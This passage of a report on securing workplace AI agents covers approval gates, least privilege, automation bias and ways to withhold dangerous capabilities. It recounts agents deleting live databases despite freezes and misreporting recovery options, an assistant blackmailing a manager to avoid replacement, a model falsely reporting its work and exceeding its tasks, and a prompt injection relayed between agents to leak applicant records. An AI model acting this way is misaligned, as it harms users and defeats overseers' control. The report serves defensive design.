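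They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent received a request to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outside address. Both agents treated the records as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated everything in the request as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent wrote to Julie and emailed the outside address.

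This is a problem for least privilege, because splitting one powerful assistant into several narrow ones is a common way to achieve it, and one that IMDA recommends. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the fault by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, and no attack then succeeded in their tests. The fix made the agents less useful, but the loss tended to be smaller for better models and was modest for the strongest. An office that uses a small, cheap model may therefore lose more usefulness than the results for the strongest models suggest.

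### Singapore's advice

Version 1.5 of the framework from Singapore's IMDA, dated May 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's authority according to least privilege, grant it only for a set time or session, and prevent it from passing to other agents. If an agent needs more authority, there should be a defined way to request it. IMDA prefers fixed rules in software to judgments by a model, and recommends closer monitoring or human review where fixed rules won't work. It makes an exception for harmful content, which takes so many forms that a model may detect it better than a rule can. A threat in an outgoing message is an example of such content.

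The framework also gives examples of limits companies have set. Dayos, which sells business software, scores each type of computer-support request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically supervise the work. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. It never handles the riskiest 10%, which include changes to permissions. The drug company MSD confines agents built into other companies' software to that software by default, because they may not have been tested across systems.

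The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The report draws on the practices of leading developers, so the principle has support well beyond one regulator. However, the report's endorsement is not independent of IMDA, whose staff helped to coordinate the Consensus. The Consensus also cautions that the evidence behind the ten principles varies considerably.

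### The cost of narrow access

Nobody can list everything an agent will need before it starts. IMDA acknowledges that most authorisation systems use fixed permissions, while agents may need permissions that change with the task and the risk. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a fixed, narrow set of permissions blocked legitimate work that crossed into other files, and temporary grants made that work possible again. These grants only partly solve the problem, because somebody still has to foresee which ones might be justified, and a new kind of request will fail until a person adds a rule.

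A company could instead show the agent every option and refuse the forbidden ones. Santos-Grueiro compared this with hiding unnecessary options, under the same rules on what the agent could do. No forbidden action went through, but blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84 when the agent saw every option. Hiding unnecessary options seems to save some wasted effort, though four short episodes are weak evidence.

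Users may also get around careful permissions. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards tools with less oversight. An employee who can't get the office assistant to read an attachment may paste it into a personal account, leaving the company with less control than before. Users' behaviour also makes default settings important. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, came with permissive settings, and although IMDA advises users to tighten them, many won't.

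The rule that people can't give an agent more access than they have themselves does little when the person has a lot of access. For example, a finance director could give an AI assistant her right to approve any payment. A company can set a lower maximum for agents than for the people they serve, which would also protect it from an employee who gives an agent all their access to save time.

The hardest objection to answer is that broad access is much of what makes an agent useful. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, gives its 26 internal agents as much information as possible, so they can warn engineers when a planned upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. An agent restricted to either department's files could not do this. The company restricts its public-facing agent far more, because strangers might manipulate it. That makes sense as protection against outside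 attacks, but the internal agents still have access to a great deal of information about the staff they work with.

Other cases suggest that narrow access can be enough. Cyber Sierra built an agent that answers security questionnaires from past answers, policy documents and a folder of evidence. The company says the agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a large financial institution. The companies chose these examples themselves, so they don't show what a typical office would gain or lose, but they show that how much an office loses by limiting access depends heavily on the job. An agent that summarises the manager's mail, for example, doesn't need permission to make payments.

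Some jobs can't be divided this way. If the manager goes on holiday and asks the assistant to deal with whatever arrives, it has to read strangers' messages, use her private mail and act on both. CaMeL's planning model could not write the steps in advance, because they depend on mail it isn't allowed to read. The Rule of Two would require a person to supervise, and Meta concedes that this may be disruptive or ineffective for work that runs in the background. The company would have to give the assistant less of the job, or have someone else check its proposals while the manager is away.

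## Human approval before irreversible actions

Most of an AI assistant's proposals need little checking because mistakes are easy to undo. A company can move a misfiled invoice next week, but it can't retrieve a manager's private letters from a newspaper. To follow Anthropic's 2025 advice on irreversible actions, the company can set up an approval gate, which holds each such action until a person allows it. The gate doesn't depend on the model's intent, but it works only if the company identifies the right actions and the person really checks them.

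### The cost of going back

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take great effort or expense. The company has to decide how much effort or expense makes an action count as irreversible. Whether an action can be reversed often changes with time. For example, a deleted file may be easy to restore for two days and impossible after that.

| Action | Restoring the earlier state | What may stay lost |
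|---|---|---|
| Deleting the finance folder, with a backup out of the assistant's reach | Copying the backup, perhaps an hour's work | Changes since the last backup |
| Deleting it without a backup | Asking suppliers and the bank for copies, over several weeks | Anything that existed only in the folder |
| Paying a known supplier twice | Asking for a refund | Usually little |
| Paying a stranger | Asking the bank to recall the money before the stranger moves it | Possibly all of it |
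| Publishing a password | Changing the password | Whatever somebody took before the change |
| Publishing the manager's letters | Taking down the page | Her privacy, because readers remember and may keep copies |
| Sending a threat | Retracting it and explaining | The recipient's peace of mind, and anything the recipient did in response |

Sending a threat is irreversible, even if the threat is empty. A company that requires human approval only for deletions and payments protects its own files and money, but not the people who receive the AI's messages.

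A sensible rule for approval considers both how bad an action's effect would be and how hard it would be to reverse, because the two don't always go together. Nobody can unsend a routine email to a customer, but it rarely does any harm. A company can pay late wages in full, but some of its staff may already have missed their rent.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their files. An office assistant that sends mail and makes payments all day would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. The study also assessed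 each call in isolation, so it could miss a harmful sequence of individually reversible steps.

### The deleted database, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a "code and action freeze" and instructions not to proceed without human approval. Lemkin was then wrongly told that the loss was permanent.

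When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) would not work. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he reports that he tried one anyway and it worked. The agent may have made up its answer or had no information about the recovery tool. Either way, a company shouldn't let the agent decide which actions are reversible. The system that stores the data can report whether a backup exists and how long it will be kept.

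The freeze consisted of instructions to the model, and no software outside the model enforced it, so it also wasn't an approval gate. Lemkin complained on 20 July that such products had no way to enforce a freeze, and wrote that the agent broke another freeze seconds later.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters most, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however carelessly somebody approves its requests. Rollback has a time limit. Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a live database, so a customer who notices a loss on the eighth day may be unable to restore the data.

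### How an approval gate works

Suppose the assistant writes a call to pay $9,400 to a supplier that isn't on the company's list. The software holds the call, and a rule determines whether a person must see it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of sorting for its programming agent. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, because the programmer can review the edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, must be checked by the user in manual mode or by a classifier built on a second model in "auto mode".

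The request asking a person to approve the payment should name the payee and the amount, identify the invoice, and state how the company could get the money back. Many real requests contain much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products ask only whether to allow an action, with no context, and that most prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action.

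Even a complete description of an agent's action may not be enough for a reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, a payment of $9,400 against a genuine invoice looks correct until the reviewer learns that the company already paid the same invoice on Tuesday.

The reviewer should also be wary of the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier also performed worse in tests when it received those messages and the results of earlier tool calls. A human reviewer may need an explanation of an unusual payment, but the essential facts should come from the payment system.

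If the reviewer approves, the software should carry out exactly the call she saw. A change to the payee or amount needs a new approval, so that the software doesn't make a payment she hasn't approved.

If the approver doesn't answer, the payment should not go through. The request can expire after a day or pass to a deputy, but silence should never count as approval. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent look for a safer method after a block, and hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the program is running where it can't prompt a user, it shuts down instead. Treating silence as refusal can leave staff unpaid if a payroll request expires over a holiday, so the company needs a deputy who is at work then.

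A refusal may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Claude Code sends the model each refusal with an instruction not to work around it, but the model can disregard that instruction. If the payment service itself requires approval, the agent needs it however it tries to make a payment.

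### Delay, undo and staged execution

A company can also make an action easier to reverse, so that fewer actions need approval beforehand.

| Method | When the effect happens | If nobody looks | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | After a person allows it | Nothing happens | A hurried reviewer approves |
| Delay | After a fixed wait, unless somebody cancels | The action goes ahead | Nobody notices in time |
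| Undo | At once, with a period for restoring the earlier state | The effect becomes permanent | The effect has already reached people or systems outside |
| Staged execution | When a person releases a batch of prepared changes | Nothing happens | One bad change goes unnoticed in a large batch |

In April 2026 an agent deleted a live database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The hosting company, Railway, already had an undo period, but the agent's request bypassed it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that customers who deleted data through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly, the data was deleted immediately. The agent had sent the command directly, using an access token it found on a user's machine that gave access to the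 customer's entire account.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so a single command wiped both. Railway, the provider, also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data but then restored it, apparently in full. Crane could not have known beforehand that it would, and a backup that the customer can't find or use without the provider's help is a poor reason to skip human approval.

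Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour period to direct commands. It also offers staged changes, which a user can inspect and discard one by one before any take effect. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

The office could similarly move deleted files to a folder that the assistant can't empty, and hold payments until a clerk releases them on Friday. It could also hold outgoing mail for ten minutes while software looks for signs of a threat and a person reads anything suspicious, because a threat can't be undone once the recipient has read it. The manager reads replies in the chat window as they appear, so the software would have to check each reply before displaying it.

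### Whether people check

People tend to rely too readily on machines, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students who had it missed more problems than students who didn't. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Approval fatigue is a different problem, in which people stop reading requests because there are too many, but both can lead people to approve actions they should reject.

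Developers' figures suggest that approval fatigue is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only 10 of 50,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.98% of them. Better evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, though they may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

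Users also turn the prompts off. In June 2026, 62% of users of the programming tool had bypassed permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 reports and the prompt was uninformative in 31; some reports involved both. Because the study collected only reports of damage, it can't show how often approval prevented damage.

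Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

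The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee working on her own company's files. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also makes the product that did better. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to hidden instructions.

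Having both a person and a classifier check each command would have helped very little in this experiment, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. A second check adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the first.

The 89% also does not apply to every kind of mistake. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic therefore still recommends careful human review, rather than auto mode, for high-stakes changes to live systems.

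Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may reflect the work they were doing.

Anthropic's February study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which works well for edits they can reverse. Watching for trouble would not have saved PocketOS's database, which TechSpot reports an AI agent wiped in nine seconds.

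Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rely on oversight that, according to the evidence, people generally can't provide. Such policies can make a faulty system look acceptable and leave the employee at the end of the process to take the blame. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt it.

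Green was writing mainly about algorithms that help officials make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It is easier to judge whether an assistant should delete the finance folder, but reviewers can still get such judgments wrong, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved clearly dangerous commands. An office can apply Green's standard by occasionally planting a harmless test request that looks dangerous and counting how often its reviewers refuse it.

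### The arithmetic of reviewing less

Suppose an agent makes 50,000 requests a year, and 10 of them would cause irreversible harm. A person who reviews them all sees about 200 each working day. If she gets tired and catches only 30% of the harmful ones, she approves the other 7.

Now suppose she reviews only irreversible actions and, with more time for each, catches 90% of the harmful ones. If the software sends her all 10 harmful requests, an average of 1 gets through. If it wrongly labels half of them as reversible, 5 never reach her and she misses an average of 0.5 of the other 5, so an average of 5.5 get through.

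Let *H* be the number of harmful requests, *m* the share that the software wrongly labels as reversible, and *c* the share of the remainder that the reviewer catches. The expected number that get through is

*H* × [*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*)].

With these figures, selective review stops more harmful requests than reviewing everything, as long as the software mislabels fewer than two-thirds of them. Improving the labels also helps more than improving the reviewer. If half the harmful requests are mislabelled, 5 get through even with a perfect reviewer. If only a quarter are mislabelled, 3.25 get through with a reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests they see.

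All of these figures are invented, and the 90% is the most doubtful. If irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the requests, as in Anthropic's sample, the reviewer would have 400 a year, or fewer than two each working day. That should prevent fatigue. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions. At that rate, 8.3 harmful requests would get through with perfect labels, more than the tired reviewer in the example would miss. Reducing the number of prompts helps only if the reviewer can understand the ones that remain.

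Reliable labels are hard to produce too. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 actions by programming agents were risky. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Risk isn't the same as irreversibility, and a company can settle some questions of reversibility by checking for a backup. But no similar check would show whether an ambiguous email would do lasting damage to somebody's reputation.

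Treating every doubtful action as irreversible, as a precaution, would again send reviewers too many requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second is not necessarily safer, because each extra request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. An agent, or an outsider controlling it, could exploit this by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one. A daily limit on requests would help, with anything over the limit waiting until the next day.

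### When the reviewer is the person threatened

Suppose a manager must approve an AI assistant's irreversible actions, and the assistant threatens to publish her letters unless she keeps it in service. If publication needs her approval, she can refuse, and the assistant can't carry out its threat. But she may not trust the approval step to block every channel it could use to publish them, particularly if the assistant has just shown that it knows about letters she never gave it.

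The threat can also influence her other decisions. The assistant might demand that she approve a payment or give it wider permissions, and she would have a personal reason to agree. She would also have a reason not to report the threat, because a report could lead the IT department to the letters. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the executive who received the threats was in charge of replacing the agent, and nobody above him was available. If the company had made him the only approver, the approval step would have depended on the person under the most pressure.

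An approval request gives the assistant a way to reach the manager who reviews it. If the request has a field for the assistant's reasons, the assistant can put the threat there, and the manager will read it just as she decides. A request with only fixed fields, which the payment system fills in, would prevent this for the same reason that structured messages limit what the assistant can tell a clerk.

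The software could remedy this by requiring a second, independent reviewer to approve irreversible actions as well. The manager could then no longer meet the assistant's demand alone, so a model that makes threats to achieve a goal would have less reason to threaten her, provided it had been told about the rule. A model that is continuing a familiar story might still write the threat, but the second reviewer could stop the payment.

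The second reviewer needs to be independent. Software outside the model should choose someone who is not involved in either the message or the decision, and the assistant should have no way to write to that person. The reviewers should decide separately, since a reviewer who sees a colleague's approval may not look closely. Both should log in to prove who they are, because the agent in the British government test invented several people to pressure a maintainer.

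If each of two reviewers independently caught 90% of harmful requests, only 1% would get past both, or an average of 0.1 of the 10 in the example. Reviewers who are tired for the same reason, or who rely on the same misleading prompt, would do much worse. The testers and the classifier made some of the same mistakes, which is a reason to expect more than 1% to get through.

A second reviewer doesn't protect the manager from being frightened if she has already read the message, so the software would need to hold any suspected threat and send it to the reviewer first. The reviewer might then read about her private life, and that exposure is part of what the message threatens. The company could reduce the intrusion by showing the reviewer only that the message mentions a private matter and makes a demand. In a two-person office, the second reviewer may have to come from outside, perhaps from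 the firm that supplies the software.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though not human approval of every irreversible action. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

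These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and delays most of the duties in the chapter that contains Article 14. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

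An assistant that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, while one that sorts job applications probably would. Even for a high-risk system, an "approve" button doesn't by itself make oversight effective. Green's objection still applies if a provider can comply with the law by designing a system that lets people intervene, without showing that they do so when it matters.

Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data such as a face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule protects people from mistaken matches and wasn't written for reviewers under threat. A company could still adopt it for the few actions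 it can't reverse, such as releasing the manager's letters or paying a large sum to a stranger.

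## Withholding dangerous capabilities

Withholding a capability is appealing because it doesn't depend on a reviewer catching the harmful action. With an approval gate, the assistant could still do the harm if a reviewer made a mistake. If the assistant doesn't know how to break into a locked mailbox, nobody has to notice the attempt and refuse it. But people use "withholding a capability" for several different measures, and some of them leave the model able to do everything it could do before.

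### What the model keeps

| Kind of withholding | What the developer or deployer does | Does the model still have the capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes material on the dangerous subject before training | Mostly not, unless the filter missed material or the model infers it from the rest |
| Unlearning | Trains a finished model further to suppress the knowledge or skill | Often yes, in a form that ordinary use doesn't bring out |
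| Refusals and classifiers | Trains the model to decline, or has a separate program block the request or the answer | Yes |
| Selected release | Gives the full model only to approved users | Yes |
| Weaker model | Uses a model that never became good enough to be dangerous | No, though a stronger model may have it |

A refusal comes from the model's trained dispositions, so a company that relies on refusals is trusting the model to behave. A classifier is a separate program and can block an answer the model would have given. Refusals may also become less reliable when a model gets tools. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), notes that models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots.

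Refusals, request classifiers and selected release mainly control what people can get from a model. They are less effective at controlling what the model does on its own initiative. If the office assistant started breaking into a mailbox while sorting invoices, a classifier that read only the staff's requests would not detect it. Restricting a model's release also does nothing to prevent breaches that begin in the developer's own test systems, as those of summer 2026 did.

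A weaker model lacks the dangerous capability, but Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that requests that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Someone might therefore still get a dangerous result from a weaker model by asking for it in pieces.

### Filtering the training data

A model learns facts by predicting text, so it is unlikely to learn a laboratory technique that its training text never mentions. The hard part is finding every mention among hundreds of millions of documents without discarding ordinary scientific text.

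*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. First, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model had compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of the documents searched contained too few of these terms to need a second check. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selected which of the remaining documents to keep. It took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

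The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text and another only on text that passed the strictest filter, which removed every document the blocklist caught without checking it with the classifier. This filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. When the researchers used the classifier in the final stage, they removed only about 5% of the documents, which suggests that the strictest filter had removed a lot of harmless text.

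O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that never presented the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they showed no loss outside biology.

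The researchers then tested whether somebody could put the missing knowledge back. They trained the models further on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, adjusting the weights about 10,000 times. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models whose only protection was added in later training.

This is a strong result for a safeguard that needs so few resources, but the attack was small too. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used less than 0.1% as much text as the models' original training. A government or a well-funded group could mount a much larger one. The models were also small and far from the best of their time, and a much larger model might infer more from the text that remains.

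The researchers tried to improve on filtering by having another model rewrite the risky documents with false biology and adding the results to the training data, expecting this to confuse the model further. The attempt failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores instead. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit hints in the questions.

### Removing a capability after training

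Unlearning starts with a model that already has the capability. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and examples of what it should retain, then trains it to do badly on the first set without changing how it handles the second.

*Deep Ignorance* also tested a leading method called circuit breaking. As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one layer of the model to the next. Circuit breaking leaves the activations for ordinary text almost unchanged. For harmful text, it turns them at right angles to what they were, so that later layers can't find the old information. In simplified form, if *a* stands for the original activations and *b* for the new ones, the training tries to reduce

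|*b* − *a*| on ordinary text + *w* × max(0, cos(*a*, *b*)) on harmful text.

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The weight *w* sets how much forgetting matters compared with retaining.

Before anyone tampered with the models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and better on the multiple-choice questions. But it was much less resistant to tampering. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, unrelated to biological weapons, quickly undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Companies routinely train models they have bought on their own documents, so one of them could restore a dangerous capability by accident. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found that later training typically leaves a capability in place under a thin "wrapper",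 which a little more training removes.

The results for unlearning gathered in 2026 are no better. In July, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of retraining by other researchers. At the pace of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 500 steps on a model of that size would take about 50 minutes. Step counts are only roughly comparable between studies because researchers use different amounts of text per step, but the gap between several hundred and 10,000 is large.

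The Consensus also reports that unlearning makes models safer but prevents some good uses of the same knowledge. It treats filtering as the leading safeguard for models that anyone can download, but adds that nobody yet understands which capabilities it works for, or how to do it well at scale and in many languages. For example, a blocklist of English terms could easily miss a paper in another language.

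### When the prompt supplies what training left out

A model whose training data left out a subject can still use information about it in the prompt. With a language model's help, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with the abstract that answered it. The filtered models did well. They lacked the knowledge but still had the general ability to read a passage and use it.

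Circuit breaking did better here because it also disrupts how a model processes harmful text in the prompt. Models with both protections resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either alone. But every combination failed when the researchers retrained the model and then gave it the abstract.

A filtered model with a web search tool can look up what its developer left out of its training data, so a company that relies on the model's ignorance has to control what the model can search. The researchers point out that anyone with such a tool could also search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. They also suggest that a developer could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and connect a filtered model to it only for trusted users. Revoking access to the database would be much easier than removing something the model has learned.

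### Fable and Mythos

Commercial developers mostly leave the capability in the model and restrict its use. In spring 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Indian Express' *Why, after warning over Mythos risk, Anthropic has launched a version of it in Claude Fable* reports that only vetted organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

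Two months later Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with Fable's safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. Anyone could use Fable, while Mythos was limited to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Classifiers screened requests to Fable for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

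Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets past the safeguards in general. This leaves room for narrower tricks. Anthropic had also set the classifiers cautiously, and they went off in less than 5% of sessions on average. A little arithmetic shows who bears the cost. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught every one while going off in 4% of sessions, 399 of every 400 interrupted sessions would belong to somebody harmless. (The malicious share and the 4% are invented.)

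Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions on sale in October, followed the same design. On 9 November Anthropic replaced them with version 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards, and says that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. At the end of November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector.

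Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's early figures for the new classifiers, which show about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before, but the drop in blocks doesn't show this, because the classifiers could have become either more accurate or more lenient.

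The division between the two versions is also less strict than it sounds. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they get fixed. These customers can use the model's skill for that purpose but can't direct it freely.

### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement with more levels. Its general model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses some cyber requests, but approved defenders can apply to a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the programme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI trained specially for security research.

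The Blue tier shows that a model can still refuse requests after the external blocks around it are removed. When OpenAI expanded the programme in August, the strongest general model in it was GPT-5.6 Sol. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* explains that Blue removed the guardrails around that model, but the model could still decline requests that would help an attacker as much as a defender. OpenAI can switch off an external block for one customer in a moment, but changing what the model itself refuses takes more training or a different model.

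On 5 November OpenAI released such a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, it is trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework. Only selected Red customers have it so far. By default their requests must come from approved networks, and OpenAI monitors whether the model's behaviour matches each customer's permissions.

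GPT-6 Cyber has more of the dangerous capability than the public model, and OpenAI relies on customer vetting, monitoring and training to keep it within set limits. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, the model exceeded those limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. These are the company's own figures, and independent checks are limited.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because OpenAI withheld it for its conduct. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI dropped the planned October release. InfoCity, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, adds in *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) that OpenAI intends to train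 further models on the same foundation and to study what caused the problems. Shelving the model protects the public from this version, but it still exists inside the company and OpenAI's staff have to contain it. Later models will be safer only if the extra training corrects the behaviour.

### The case for an absent capability

If a model can't design a dangerous virus, nobody needs to know whether it would try to. Training a model's dispositions can't provide the same assurance, because a developer can never be sure that such training has worked in every situation.

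Withholding a dangerous capability applies only when the capability is gone from the model, which excludes refusals, classifiers and selective release. Even with filtering and unlearning, the developer must be able to separate the dangerous capability from the useful ones, or the model won't be worth using. Someone must also be able to confirm that the capability is missing, and it must stay missing after the model leaves the developer's control.

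### Dangerous skills and useful ones

Biology comes closest to meeting the first condition. Building a biological weapon depends largely on specialised knowledge from a small part of the literature, and *Deep Ignorance* found that a model could lack that knowledge and still do well in other areas. Within biology, dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge, because a vaccine researcher and a bioterrorist may both want to know how a virus mutates. Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research tasks, which suggests that Anthropic hasn't found a way to block only the dangerous requests.

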